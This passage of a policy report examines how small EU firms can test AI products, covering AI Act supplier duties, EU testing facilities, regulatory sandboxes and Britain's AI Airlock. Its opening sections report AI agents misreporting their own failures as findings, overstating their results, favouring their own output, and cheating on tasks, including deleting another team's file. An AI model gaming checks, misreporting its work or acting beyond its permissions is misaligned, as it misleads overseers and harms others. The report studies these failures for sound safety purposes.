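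However, there is still a gap between work that passes tests and work that is acceptable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The two best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its test runs returned no answer, and then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. This kind of mistake is a particular concern for a small firm, because a fault in the test set-up would enter the safety file as a fact about the product. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that agents trying to match a new training technique achieved at most 15% of its gains, and their subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise".

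A follow-up to the Epoch tests weakens the case for asking a second model to check the first. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that none of six newer models met Epoch's employee standard on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A stronger model may not help, because a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse.

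A checker that shares the drafter's blind spots leaves more errors in a safety file. Suppose a model drafts 100 test reports and 10 contain a serious error. An independent checker that catches 80% of errors misses two. If the checker shares the drafter's blind spot for half of the errors, it misses those five and catches four of the other five, so six remain. The water firm's trip has the same weakness when it shares a sensor with the controller.

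A firm can sensibly let AI propose hazards, generate test cases, write test code and draft the file. People should set the pass limits, and an agent that fixes the product should have no permission to edit the tests. A person with the relevant expertise should then check a random sample of the results, including some that the AI marked as passes.

### What the upstream developer owes

A small firm can get some answers only from the upstream developer, the company whose model or component it builds into its product. Suppose the invented X-ray firm starts from an image model it bought and tests its finished software on a public archive of chest X-rays. If the upstream developer trained the model on the same archive, the test score will be inflated, and the firm can't tell this from the software alone.

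Article 25 of the AI Act covers such relationships, and the European Union's 2026 amendment made it more specific. A firm that turns somebody else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider. The water firm would do this if it bought a general forecasting system and used it to set chlorine doses. The original maker then has to cooperate, which includes:

- supplying enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies
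- telling the new provider about known limitations and failure modes
- giving targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

This duty disappears if the original maker has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Makers have good reason to add that sentence to their terms, since it is easy to do. Article 25 also protects trade secrets, so even a cooperative maker may describe its training data without handing it over.

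Under paragraph 4 of the article, a firm building a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and components must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the firm will get. The exception for ruled-out uses does not apply here, but a supplier can still refuse to sell. A 12-person customer has little bargaining power, although the amendment helps by adding fines for breaches of both duties.

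Anyone who publishes a tool or component under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the written agreement, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model.

| What the small firm builds on | What it can demand under Article 25 |
|---|---|
| A commercial component | A written agreement on information and access |
| An open-source component, such as a small image model | Nothing |
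| An open-source general-purpose model | A written agreement, if it can find someone to sign |
| A finished system that it turns into a high-risk one | Documentation, failure modes and access, unless the maker ruled out that use |
| Anything inside the invented robot firm's arm | Nothing, because machinery is outside this article |

Having an open-source model's files on its own computers partly makes up for a firm's lack of a legal claim on the developer. The firm can test the model as much as it likes and keep the same version for years, whereas a supplier that hosts a model can change or withdraw it. But the firm still lacks the model's history, including its training data. The X-ray firm could avoid the archive problem by testing on recent, unpublished hospital images.

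None of these rights exists yet, because they take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules. The Commission's planned AI rules for machinery don't have to reproduce Article 25, so the robot firm may never get them. All three firms should ask for the same rights in their purchase contracts now, along with notice before the supplier changes the model.

### What published model tests are good for

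A firm that builds on a well-known language model can also look up how the model behaved in tests run by others. Gray Swan's tracker covers 78 models and 17 benchmarks, and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios and repeating each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

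Cheating rates differ enough between models to guide a firm's choice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so a firm has to check the exact version, not just the brand. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. This is a drawback for small firms, which may prefer open models for the control they give.

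For the three invented firms, the tracker is most useful for choosing the coding agent that writes their tests. An agent that cheats in half of its runs might well make a failing chlorine test pass by changing the limit. The tracker doesn't cover the firms' own products, such as the X-ray classifier and the dosing controller, and none of its nine risk areas concerns medical devices, industrial control or robots.

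An average can also hide where a model cheats. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a cheating rate of 4.1%. A model could reach about that figure by cheating occasionally in every scenario, or by cheating every time in one scenario out of 25. A firm whose own task resembles that one scenario needs the results for each scenario.

A high cheating rate is a good reason to reject a model. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about more serious settings, and InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to worse behaviour. A low rate is less informative and doesn't certify a product, because an assessor has to judge the finished system, with its own instructions, sensors and users, and Gray Swan tested none of those.

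### Where a firm's own tests stop counting

A firm's engineers tend to test for the failures they thought of when designing the product. The invented X-ray firm can reduce this problem cheaply by asking a hospital to choose the test images, keep the diagnoses to itself and score the software's answers. The firm then has no way to tune the software to the test, but it still decides which hospital to ask and whether to publish a bad result.

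Data from other sites is harder to replace. In a 2018 paper in *PLOS Medicine*, John Zech and colleagues trained a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. The model ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 82% of the time on X-rays from a third. It had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, and pneumonia was much more common at one than the other. More testing at the original hospitals would not have revealed the drop.

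By law, a firm's own tests also can't replace a notified body's certificate where one is required. The X-ray firm needs one, and the robot firm probably does too. The notified body will read the X-ray firm's test reports, and good reports may shorten its review. The water firm doesn't need a certificate, so nobody outside the firm has to check its 36 test cases for mistakes before its system is used on a town's drinking water.

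## What do shared testing facilities offer small firms?

Small firms can test AI products at reduced prices, sometimes for free, at testing and experimentation facilities (TEFs), which are EU-funded networks of laboratories, hospitals and pilot plants. TEFs can supply data and equipment that a firm of 12 or 30 people lacks. But they can't approve a product, and their discounts are due to run out before the AI Act's requirements apply to medical devices.

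### Who runs them and who pays

The two networks that matter most to the invented firms are TEF-Health, for medical AI and robots, and AI-MATTERS, for manufacturing. The others are agrifoodTEF for farming, CitCom.ai for cities and the newer EnerTEF for energy. The original four have €40 million to €60 million each, according to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*. Half the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for putting digital technology into use. The partners must find the rest, mostly from their national governments.

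Little of this money built new laboratories. TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities* includes the Commission's answers to applicants, which show that it wanted to upgrade existing sites and that its grants don't cover buildings. A "facility" is therefore a consortium whose members keep their own staff, prices and contracts. Charité, the Berlin university hospital, coordinates TEF-Health's 52 partners in nine countries. CEA-List, a French public research institute, coordinates AI-MATTERS, which has partners in eight countries.

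The networks mainly take products at levels 6 to 8 of the nine-level technology readiness scale (TRL). At level 6 a firm has demonstrated its technology in a realistic setting, at level 7 it has demonstrated a prototype in actual use, and at level 8 the system is complete and qualified.

### Applying for a service

The hypothetical X-ray firm would open an account on TEF-Health's platform, pick a service from the catalogue and choose between a fast track and a subsidised route. Firms often apply for the subsidised route through a call with a deadline. Health Data Hub, the French public body that manages access to health data, issued one such call, *TEF-Health Call #3* (2026). It offered small firms free help with study design, three years of free secure computing space and partial payment of database fees.

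A jury scored each application on 13 criteria. Of the 100 points, 30 were for the product's novelty, its technical soundness and the medical need it meets, and 25 were for the team and its plans. No criterion covered how badly a failure could hurt a patient. The hypothetical X-ray firm might lose points for novelty because software for collapsed lungs has been on the American market since 2019, even though later products need testing as much as the first.

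AI-MATTERS has no single procedure for access. Some of its sites use open calls, and others negotiate case by case. The hypothetical robot firm would probably start by phoning the nearest site.

### How state-aid rules set the discount

EU law restricts public subsidies that favour particular companies, and a discounted test is such a subsidy. Each site therefore draws up a price list. The difference between the listed price and what the firm pays counts as state aid, and the site gives the firm a statement of the amount.

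Two exceptions make the discounts legal. The rule for minor ("de minimis") aid lets a firm receive up to €300,000 over three years, and Health Data Hub used this rule to cut its price to zero. The General Block Exemption Regulation, which permits certain kinds of aid without prior approval, has a separate allowance for innovation support. A Portuguese call published by TEF-Health set the limit for this support at €220,000 over three years.

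TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health* (2026) gives Belgian prices from May 2026, which show how much discounts vary within one country. The last column assumes a job of 20 eight-hour days.

| Provider and service | List price | Reduced price | Aid on a 20-day job |
|---|---|---|---|
| CETIC, penetration testing | €1,144 a day | €858 a day | €5,720 |
| Multitel, AI performance evaluation | €1,000–€1,300 a day | €700–€1,000 a day | About €6,000 |
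| HUmani, biostatistics | €265 an hour | €202 an hour | €10,080 |
| VITO, AI evaluation | €175 an hour | €0–€100 an hour | €12,000–€28,000 |

The invented X-ray firm budgeted €24,000 for 20 days of adversarial testing. At CETIC's reduced price, 20 days cost €17,160, which would save the firm about 4% of its yearly compliance cost. Free access to suitable images would be worth more, since the firm budgeted €62,000 for test images and labels.

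The price also depends on where a firm is based and who owns it. The Commission told applicants that small firms should be able to use any site, whether or not their own government had contributed. The Portuguese call nevertheless required firms to be established in Portugal. Health Data Hub accepted firms from the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area, but only if nobody outside the area held shares in them. If an American fund owned 30% of the invented X-ray firm, the firm would still count as an SME under the AI Act but would be ineligible for that call.

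*Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Commission, found that testing sites struggle to set prices small firms can afford, because overheads differ and state-aid rules complicate sales across borders. It recommends vouchers for cross-border access.

### What happens after 2027

TEF-Health, a five-year project that began in January 2023, and AI-MATTERS both run until 2027. The Commission allowed free services only during the funded period and required every applicant to present a business plan for the years after it. According to slides from a July 2026 webinar (European Commission, 2026), TEF-Health is to continue past 2027, but the slides give no source of funding.

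The postponement of the AI Act's requirements gave firms more time, but it also moved much of their testing to a period in which they may have to pay full price. The requirements now reach the invented water firm on 2 December 2027, four weeks before the funded period ends, and the invented X-ray firm seven months after the period ends. Under the Act's original calendar, both dates fell within the funded period.

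At CETIC, losing the discount would raise the price by a third. A service that is now free could become unaffordable. Higher prices would matter most for retesting, because a firm that updates its model every few months needs a new measurement each time. The X-ray firm should book its first evaluation before the end of 2027, especially as the MDR already requires the evidence.

### One evaluation, from data to report

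LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, sells an evaluation through TEF-Health that generally takes about two months, according to TEF-Health's *Virtual services*. For the invented X-ray firm it might go like this:

1. LNE builds a test set or gets one from a partner, such as a hospital, and checks its quality. It would need to know who made each diagnosis and whether the firm had trained on images from the same hospital.
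2. LNE writes a protocol that fixes the software version, the measures and what counts as a correct answer.
3. It runs the software on the test set.
4. If the firm wants, it repeats the run under harder conditions. LNE's tools can add electrical noise, blur the image, or delete the lines and columns that a failing detector would lose. A separate test feeds the system deliberately wrong data.
5. It analyses the results and writes a report detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test.

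Suppose the set contains 139 X-rays with a collapsed lung, and the software flags 130 of them, or 93.5%. With dead lines added to the images, it flags only 112. The firm could then add a check that rejects images from a faulty detector, and LNE could run the test again.

The report would go into the firm's technical file, and the firm could show it to hospitals and investors. LNE overstates the service by advertising it as a way to meet the AI Act's accuracy requirement, because the firm still has to argue that the 93.5% LNE measures is enough. A result of 93.5% on only 139 positive X-rays is too close to 90% to support a claim of at least 90%, whoever runs the test. The report also would not show that radiologists reach patients sooner, which the clinical evaluation has to address.

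LNE's first customer through TEF-Health was Median Technologies, a French maker of cancer-imaging software. According to Simmonds and colleagues, LNE first read the design documents, risk analysis and evaluation plan to find missing information. It later measured the system's performance on validated data, according to EBRAINS's *Service Provider's Pitches #1*. This order suits a small firm because a measurement is of little use until the firm has written down exactly what it claims.

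### Testing robots and water treatment

The AI-MATTERS network offered 325 services, according to an undated presentation. At its Czech site, customers can test robots in a mock industrial setting with precise optical tracking. The hypothetical robot firm could use equipment like this to measure how far its robot arm travels after somebody steps in the way.

FBK's *AI for manufacturing* (2026) describes the Italian research institute's work for Robotizr, a company whose platform programs industrial robots. FBK used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software cannot enter a forbidden state. The invented robot firm could use this method on the code that turns "person detected" into a stop command, but not on the detector itself, which has no written specification to check against.

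Another customer, the software company CASP, tested a module that plans the work of several robots. Futurium's *From Testing to Deployment* reports that minor reconfigurations took 5.5 hours instead of one to two months, and that the robots avoided every collision. It does not give the number of trials, so the collision result means little. Even if the robots had completed 300 manoeuvres without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as one in 100.

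None of the networks specialises in drinking water, although CitCom.ai covers urban services. The most relevant public test plant for the invented water firm may be the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It has run since 2015 with money from Singapore's Ministry of Defence. The small working plant filters about 19 litres a minute in six stages, one of which doses chemicals, including a chlorine compound. Researchers there recorded 11 days of operation, attacked the plant 36 times during the last four days, and shared the data.

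The water firm could replay those recordings to see whether its software notices false sensor readings. But it couldn't learn from them how its own controller would have affected the water, because a different controller set the doses. To test that, it would need time on the plant itself, which at 19 litres a minute would not reproduce a storm or a town's pipe network.

The European networks spread their money over hundreds of services, while Singapore concentrated on a plant that people are allowed to attack. The European approach suits the X-ray firm because hospitals already hold the images it needs. The water firm would gain more from a shared pilot plant, which it could hardly afford to build itself.

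### What the facilities have delivered

TEF-Health's *Impact* page, which draws its figures from the network's platform, reports that TEF-Health had signed 158 contracts with 100 organisations by August 2026. Of the 98 organisations whose size the platform records, 95% were SMEs. Only 23 of the contracts crossed a national border.

Even if every contract was for a different service, 188 of the 346 services in the catalogue had no customer. The figures include contracts as soon as they are signed, so some of the work may be unfinished.

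TEF-Health has €60 million for five years. At an even rate of spending, it would have used about €43 million by August, or roughly €270,000 per contract. That average overstates the cost of one test, because the money also paid for equipment, data and methods that later customers can use. How far the average falls depends heavily on how many of those customers TEF-Health attracts.

TEF-Health has reached 100 organisations, or roughly one for every 370 small and medium-sized medical technology companies in Europe. But most of those companies make no AI, and many sell only simple devices that never go to a notified body. The FDA's list has 950 AI-enabled devices from makers all over the world, so TEF-Health may have reached a substantial share of Europe's small makers of medical AI.

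The network also reports that products rose by an average of 0.9 levels on the readiness scale per contract. The scale measures how near a product is to the market, and a product can move up without becoming safer. The invented X-ray firm would rise from level 6 to level 7 by demonstrating its prototype in a working hospital, even if the software missed one collapsed lung in five.

The figure also creates an awkward incentive. A test that uncovers a dangerous fault and sends the firm back to the laboratory would add nothing to the average, although it may be the most valuable service the network provides. Health Data Hub also lets firms declare their own starting level and awards points to products that seem likely to rise. Nobody knows how far the same firms would have advanced without help. Counts of the faults testers found, and of the products firms changed as a result, would be better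 evidence about safety.

AI-MATTERS does not appear to have published a comparable total. Its presentation names VLM Robotics as the first customer, with the contract still under negotiation. The Czech partners had 200 million crowns (about €8 million) for services to SMEs, according to the Czech Technical University (2024), but this doesn't show how many firms they served. The European Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025) reports that the EU's digital innovation hubs, which advise companies on adopting technology, had served more than 54,600 companies, but its passage on the testing facilities gives no number of users.

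The main independent evaluation, by Simmonds and colleagues, contains little evidence on results. It covers the period up to the end of 2024, when the networks had been open for less than a year. For the part on testing facilities, the evaluators interviewed operators and read published success stories, and they took the Median case from TEF-Health's own website. They didn't measure whether testing made any product safer.

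### Does a facility's report count in a conformity assessment?

A testing facility's report has no special legal status. The Commission told applicants that the networks should not replace certification bodies. The maker submits the report as part of its own evidence, and the notified body decides how far to trust it. Under the AI Act, a notified body that is not satisfied with the maker's tests must run its own. The Act requires notified bodies to take positive account of reports from regulatory sandboxes, but it has no such rule for reports from testing facilities.

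A good test report can still save time. It should include the full protocol, the software version and the complete results, because the MDR requires these details, not just a summary. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for the competence of testing laboratories, also helps if it covers the particular test. The Commission welcomed such expertise in the networks but did not require it, so a firm should ask whether a facility has it. The firm should also send the test plan to its notified body before booking, so that any objection, such as to the choice of images, comes before two months of work.

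The robot firm has another option, because machinery law lets a notified body that examines a design commission tests from someone else. If the body chose an AI-MATTERS site, the results would count as part of the assessment because the body itself would have ordered them.

Help with documents may shorten an assessment more than testing does. XOResearch, which makes the heart-recording analysis software Cardio.AI, had unresolved comments from a notified body and faults found in quality audits. Through TEF-Health, Instituto Pedro Nunes in Portugal revised the technical file and helped to resolve the faults, according to the European Commission's slides. The product then received a class IIa certificate under the MDR. This is the institute's account of its own success, and the software was already in clinical use, so it may well have been certified without this help. Still, an outside body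 did accept a file that a facility had helped to repair.

### When the tester is also an assessor

Advice of this kind creates a conflict of interest if the adviser has ties to the assessor. LNE lists subsidised testing, help with evaluation plans, and certification of AI processes together. It also owns GMED, a French notified body for medical devices. The MDR forbids a notified body to advise a maker on a device it assesses or to be linked to an organisation that gives such advice.

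On a plain reading, a firm that pays LNE for advice on its quality system can't take the same device to GMED. Testing alone is not consultancy, so an LNE measurement should be less of a problem. But it is harder to separate the two if LNE also helped design the firm's evaluation plan. The invented X-ray firm should settle this with GMED before signing anything, or plan to use a different notified body. LNE's own certificates don't replace the one that the MDR requires.

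One reason to accept this awkwardness is that laboratories can give better advice when they know what assessors reject. EBRAINS notes that LNE draws on notified bodies' experience in its services. Excluding everyone with certification experience from the networks would leave small firms with worse help.

The "Union AI testing support structures" in Article 84 of the AI Act don't solve the problem of legal weight, because they serve the authorities. The Commission designates them to test products for market surveillance authorities (which check products already on sale), develop new test methods, and give independent technical advice to those authorities, the Commission and the AI Board. A firm has no right to book one, and an ordinary testing facility doesn't become one automatically.

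If the Commission designated a laboratory that also belongs to a TEF network, an authority might ask it to examine a product that it had earlier helped to improve. The laboratory would have to step aside, because its advice would not be independent. Of the three invented firms, the water firm is the most likely to have its product examined by a designated laboratory without ever having dealt with an outside tester, because its controller can go on sale with no external check. The controller's first independent test might then be part of an authority's investigation into an accident.

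## What does a regulatory sandbox do for a small firm?

A regulatory sandbox lets a small firm develop or test its product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. At the end, the regulator writes a report that later assessors must take into account, which they don't have to do with a testing facility's report. But the regulator does not approve the product, and the firm must still compensate anyone the product injures. The best study of sandboxes, from finance, found that they help firms raise money, but nobody has shown that they make products safer.

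### From application to exit report

Every EU member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the AI Act originally required, though states may share one. The Commission set out the details in an implementing regulation of 10 November 2026. *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), a page on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the regulation's preamble.

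SMEs take part free of charge unless their project causes exceptional costs. They also get priority if they meet the selection criteria and have a registered office or branch in the EU. The authority must answer an application within three months, and a rejected firm can appeal.

The authority chooses between applicants by considering how novel the system is, what regulators would learn from it, and how many projects its staff can handle. Novelty can include better safety performance, which helps the invented X-ray firm because software that detects collapsed lungs is no longer new. But under the preamble, firms with an unsettled legal question get preference. The invented water firm has a good case for a place, because the law doesn't settle whether to judge its chlorine controller with or without the independent safety trips working.

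If the water firm gets a place, it agrees a sandbox plan with the authority, covering the aims, methods, timetable and safeguards. The plan might start with two months in a simulator. For the next three months, the controller could calculate doses at a real water works while the existing equipment keeps running the pump. The controller would run the pump only after both stages, with the trips in place. The authority gives guidance throughout, and can suspend or end the tests if it finds a significant risk that nobody can reduce.

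After the sandbox, the firm receives an exit report on the results and lessons. It can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed. Neither document gives a presumption of conformity, and leaving the sandbox doesn't count as approval. But notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take both documents "positively into account" to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". This wording is vague. A notified body might accept a test from the sandbox without repeating it, but it still has to reach its own judgement on the X-ray firm's file. No notified body assesses the water firm, so its report would matter mainly to customers, or to an authority investigating an accident.

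### Fines, damage and data

A firm that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't receive an administrative fine under the AI Act for what it does in the sandbox. This protection is of limited value to a small firm. The invented X-ray firm's maximum fine for breaking the high-risk requirements is €45,000, and the Act doesn't regulate ordinary laboratory testing before sale. The protection also covers fines under other laws if the authority responsible for them took an active part in the sandbox and gave guidance. This could be worth far more, since the maximum fine under EU data protection law is at least €20 million, even for a firm of 12 people.

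A firm in a sandbox remains liable for damage it causes to other people. If the invented water firm's controller underdosed a town's water during a supervised test, the residents could sue the firm just as they could outside a sandbox. A firm of 20 people should ask its insurer about the test before it signs the plan.

Article 59 may matter more to the X-ray firm, because it lets firms in a sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The AI must serve a substantial public interest, such as diagnosing disease or keeping critical infrastructure safe. The firm must need the data to meet one of the Act's high-risk requirements, and anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate. It must also process the data in a separate, protected environment, make no decisions about the people concerned, and delete the data afterwards. A hospital must still agree to hand over its X-rays,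 but the firm would have a clearer legal basis for asking.

### A late start

The postponement leaves firms little time to use a sandbox before the rules apply. Suppose the invented water firm applies to a sandbox on the day it opens, 2 August 2027, and the authority takes the full three months to decide. The firm would start on 2 November, one month before the requirements apply to its controller. On the same schedule, the X-ray firm would have nine months.

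Some countries will be ready sooner than others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act, reports that by 17 June 2026 only nine member states had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires. Twelve had done so in part, and six had designated none. The institute also notes that Lithuania has started sandbox pilots.

### Testing on real patients, plants and factory floors

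Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, firms can test a high-risk system in its intended setting without joining a sandbox. The article originally covered only listed uses, such as critical infrastructure. A 2026 amendment extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, including medical devices. The change has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

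The firm sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the firm may go ahead, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test can last six months, with one extension of another six. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Qualified staff must supervise the test and be able to reverse or disregard the AI's recommendations. The firm has to report serious incidents, and the authority can inspect without warning.

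Machinery is in Section B, so a separate provision, Article 60a, covers the invented robot firm. It lets member states allow real-world testing but doesn't require them to. A state that allows it must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission of it. The firm must also agree its plan with the authority, and can't treat a lack of reply as approval.

| Invented firm | Real-world testing inside a sandbox | Real-world testing outside a sandbox |
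|---|---|---|
| X-ray | Yes, with the medical device authority involved | Article 60, but device law on studies with patients still applies |
| Water | Yes | Article 60, if the controller is high-risk |
| Robot | Only once machinery law contains the AI requirements | Article 60a, if the country has a framework |

Article 60a lists safeguards to copy from Article 60 but omits the one about reversing or disregarding the AI's output, perhaps because the legislators thought that nobody can reverse a robot's movement. Somebody can still stop the robot, and a national framework should provide for that.

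Consent is the hardest condition for the water firm. The Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test, and it's unclear whether drinking the water counts as participating. If it does, the firm needs consent from the whole town, and it can't honour a refusal because everyone has the same supply. Otherwise, a firm could experiment on a town's water without asking the people who drink it. In practice, the firm can let the controller calculate doses without operating the pump. This yields months of data from a real plant without exposing anyone to the controller's doses, but it doesn't show how the water would have responded to them.

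The AI Act also gives the firm an awkward incentive to conclude that its controller isn't a safety component and therefore isn't high-risk. On that conclusion, Article 60 doesn't apply and the firm needs no permission under the Act to test on a live plant, although the water utility may still refuse to allow the test.

### What Britain's AI Airlock tested

Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, opened the AI Airlock in April 2024. When it chose five technologies for the pilot, it stated that selection "does not constitute a regulatory approval". The five included a Philips tool that drafts part of a radiology report, a service that monitors hospital AI for falling performance, and an OncoFlow tool that supports decisions about cancer treatment. OncoFlow tested its tool in simulated clinical settings and improved how the tool explains its advice, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA*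 (2026).

The second phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock sandbox ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and received 51 applications for seven places (*AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026).

| Product | What it does | Main question | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes clinical notes from conversations | When does note-taking become clinical advice? | Several environments |
| Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Chat and monitoring for weight loss | When does a wellness product become a medical device? | Simulation only |
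| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Summarises hospital stays at discharge | Can a health service data platform monitor it after release? | Several environments |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How does a firm monitor a device when patients are rare? | Simulation only |
| DeepX AI | Triages skin lesions for cancer | How does a firm detect bias between skin tones? | Simulation only |
| PANProfiler Colorectal (Panakeia) | Reads tissue slides for bowel cancer | Which measures of accuracy suit it? | Several environments |
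| Octopath | Reads tissue slides for cancer | How should a firm manage retraining? | Simulation only |

The most useful numbers come from TORTUS, a product built on a large language model. Its makers tested two safety mechanisms, first in a virtual environment and then on real consultations. One removes invented content, and it worked in both settings. The other blocks attempts to manipulate the system. It kept the product within its purpose in the virtual tests but made no significant difference in real consultations, because clinicians weren't trying to manipulate it. About 39% of real notes contained material outside the product's intended purpose, such as content that goes beyond documentation, when no guardrails were active, and 20% still did when they were.

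Testing against attackers doesn't replace testing with ordinary users, so the invented X-ray firm shouldn't spend its whole budget on attack tests. A disclaimer doesn't keep a product within its intended purpose. Even with guardrails, a fifth of notes went out of scope, which is a lot for a product whose legal classification depends on staying in scope.

The MHRA also concluded that human oversight weakens as clinicians come to trust a product. TORTUS had a precision score of 0.989 (1 is perfect) in real use, and workshop participants expected clinicians to check such a product less carefully over time. The invented X-ray firm could watch for this by tracking whether the time radiologists spend on unflagged X-rays falls.

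Another finding, about thresholds, is that a change can be statistically detectable without mattering to patients. A small firm has a worse problem when a change does matter to patients but the firm has too little data to detect it. Suppose the X-ray software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 85%. With a sample of 139 collapsed lungs, the firm could only place the new figure between about 79% and 91%, so it couldn't be sure that anything had changed. Yet the software would be leaving one more patient in 20 with a collapsed lung off the urgent list.

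The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* says that the firms carried out all the tests and analyses themselves, while the regulator helped to frame the questions and advised on methods. The results are therefore the firms' own evidence about their products, though a firm has little reason to exaggerate a figure like 39%. An independent evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton found that participants were satisfied and wanted above all for the regulator to turn the lessons into clearer guidance. The MHRA has recommended new guidance on planned updates to AI devices, which British law doesn't yet formally provide for. It has funding for a three-year third phase from April 2026.

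### Spain's 12 systems and 16 guides

According to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), Spain opened its sandbox in 2025, before any other member state, and admitted 12 high-risk systems. They came from essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery and in vitro diagnostics, so each of the three invented firms works in a field close to at least one of these.

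The main public result of Spain's sandbox is a set of 16 guides that AESIA, the country's AI supervisory agency, published in December 2025. They include guides to risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and technical documentation, and a manual for using checklists. For a firm with no compliance department, the guides are probably more useful than a place in the sandbox, since anyone can use them and most of the harmonised standards don't exist yet. They aren't binding, and they predate the 2026 amendment, so a firm should check dates and SME reliefs elsewhere. The guides explain how to comply, but they aren't evidence that the 12 systems in the sandbox became safer.

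### Sandboxes that relax the rules

Apart from the protection from fines and the data rule, the AI Act's sandboxes don't exempt a firm from much. Other schemes go further.

In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which it would temporarily change or switch off particular rules for firms testing AI under supervision. It suggested areas including healthcare and robotics in manufacturing, and proposed to exempt safety protections and fundamental rights from these changes. It took evidence until January 2026 on whether central government or individual regulators should run the lab. The Airlock, by contrast, leaves existing device law in force and examines how it applies to AI.

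In the US, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can already sign an agreement that eases state requirements for a firm for up to 12 months, with one extension. In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor's decision each time. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Even if they found no mistakes in a class, its true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, so the state would need to keep checking. A state can't waive federal law, so the invented X-ray firm would still need clearance from the FDA, and Utah's scheme would help it little.

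On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed common principles for regulatory sandboxes of every kind. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states have now agreed to the principles, according to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 4 December 2026). The principles allow temporary exemptions, but they are only a recommendation and don't change the AI Act's requirements.

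### The evidence from finance

The best data on regulatory sandboxes come from the one that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened in 2016 for financial technology firms. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues studied it in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024).

Firms that entered the FCA's sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any rose by about half. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The FCA picked promising firms, so comparing them with firms outside the sandbox would mislead. For a fairer comparison, the study used firms admitted in later groups, which were also good enough to get in but hadn't yet done so.

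The design removes much of the selection problem but not all of it. A firm may apply just when it is ready to launch and looking for investors, in which case some of the extra money would have come anyway.

These findings don't measure safety, because the researchers counted money, survival and patents and didn't compare complaints, losses or injuries among customers. A firm could spend the extra money on better testing, but it could also use it to sell a flawed product to more hospitals.

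The result may not carry over to medical devices or machinery either, because an AI Act sandbox removes a smaller obstacle. A financial start-up often can't serve any customers without a licence, and the FCA could give it a restricted one for the test. An AI Act sandbox doesn't give the invented X-ray firm even a limited certificate.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that sandboxes have too few places. The Airlock's second phase took about one applicant in seven. If all 27 member states matched Spain, the EU would have 324 places for all the sectors the Act covers. Defenders reply that the lessons also reach firms that never take part, and the Spanish guides support this. But under the AI Act, an exit report is published only if the firm and the authority both agree, and the firms whose failures would teach others the most have the least reason to agree. Since the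 places are free, authorities could require firms to accept a published summary of the faults as a condition of entry.

A second difficulty is that regulators tend to admit firms that would have done well anyway. The implementing regulation lets authorities consider how mature a proposal is, which favours firms that already have good engineers. Cornelli and colleagues correct for this fairly well when studying funding, but nobody has tried to do so for safety. A sandbox with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then compare incidents and failed assessments between the firms it admitted and those it turned away. Seven admitted firms would be far too few to reveal a difference, so the member states would have to pool their results over several years.

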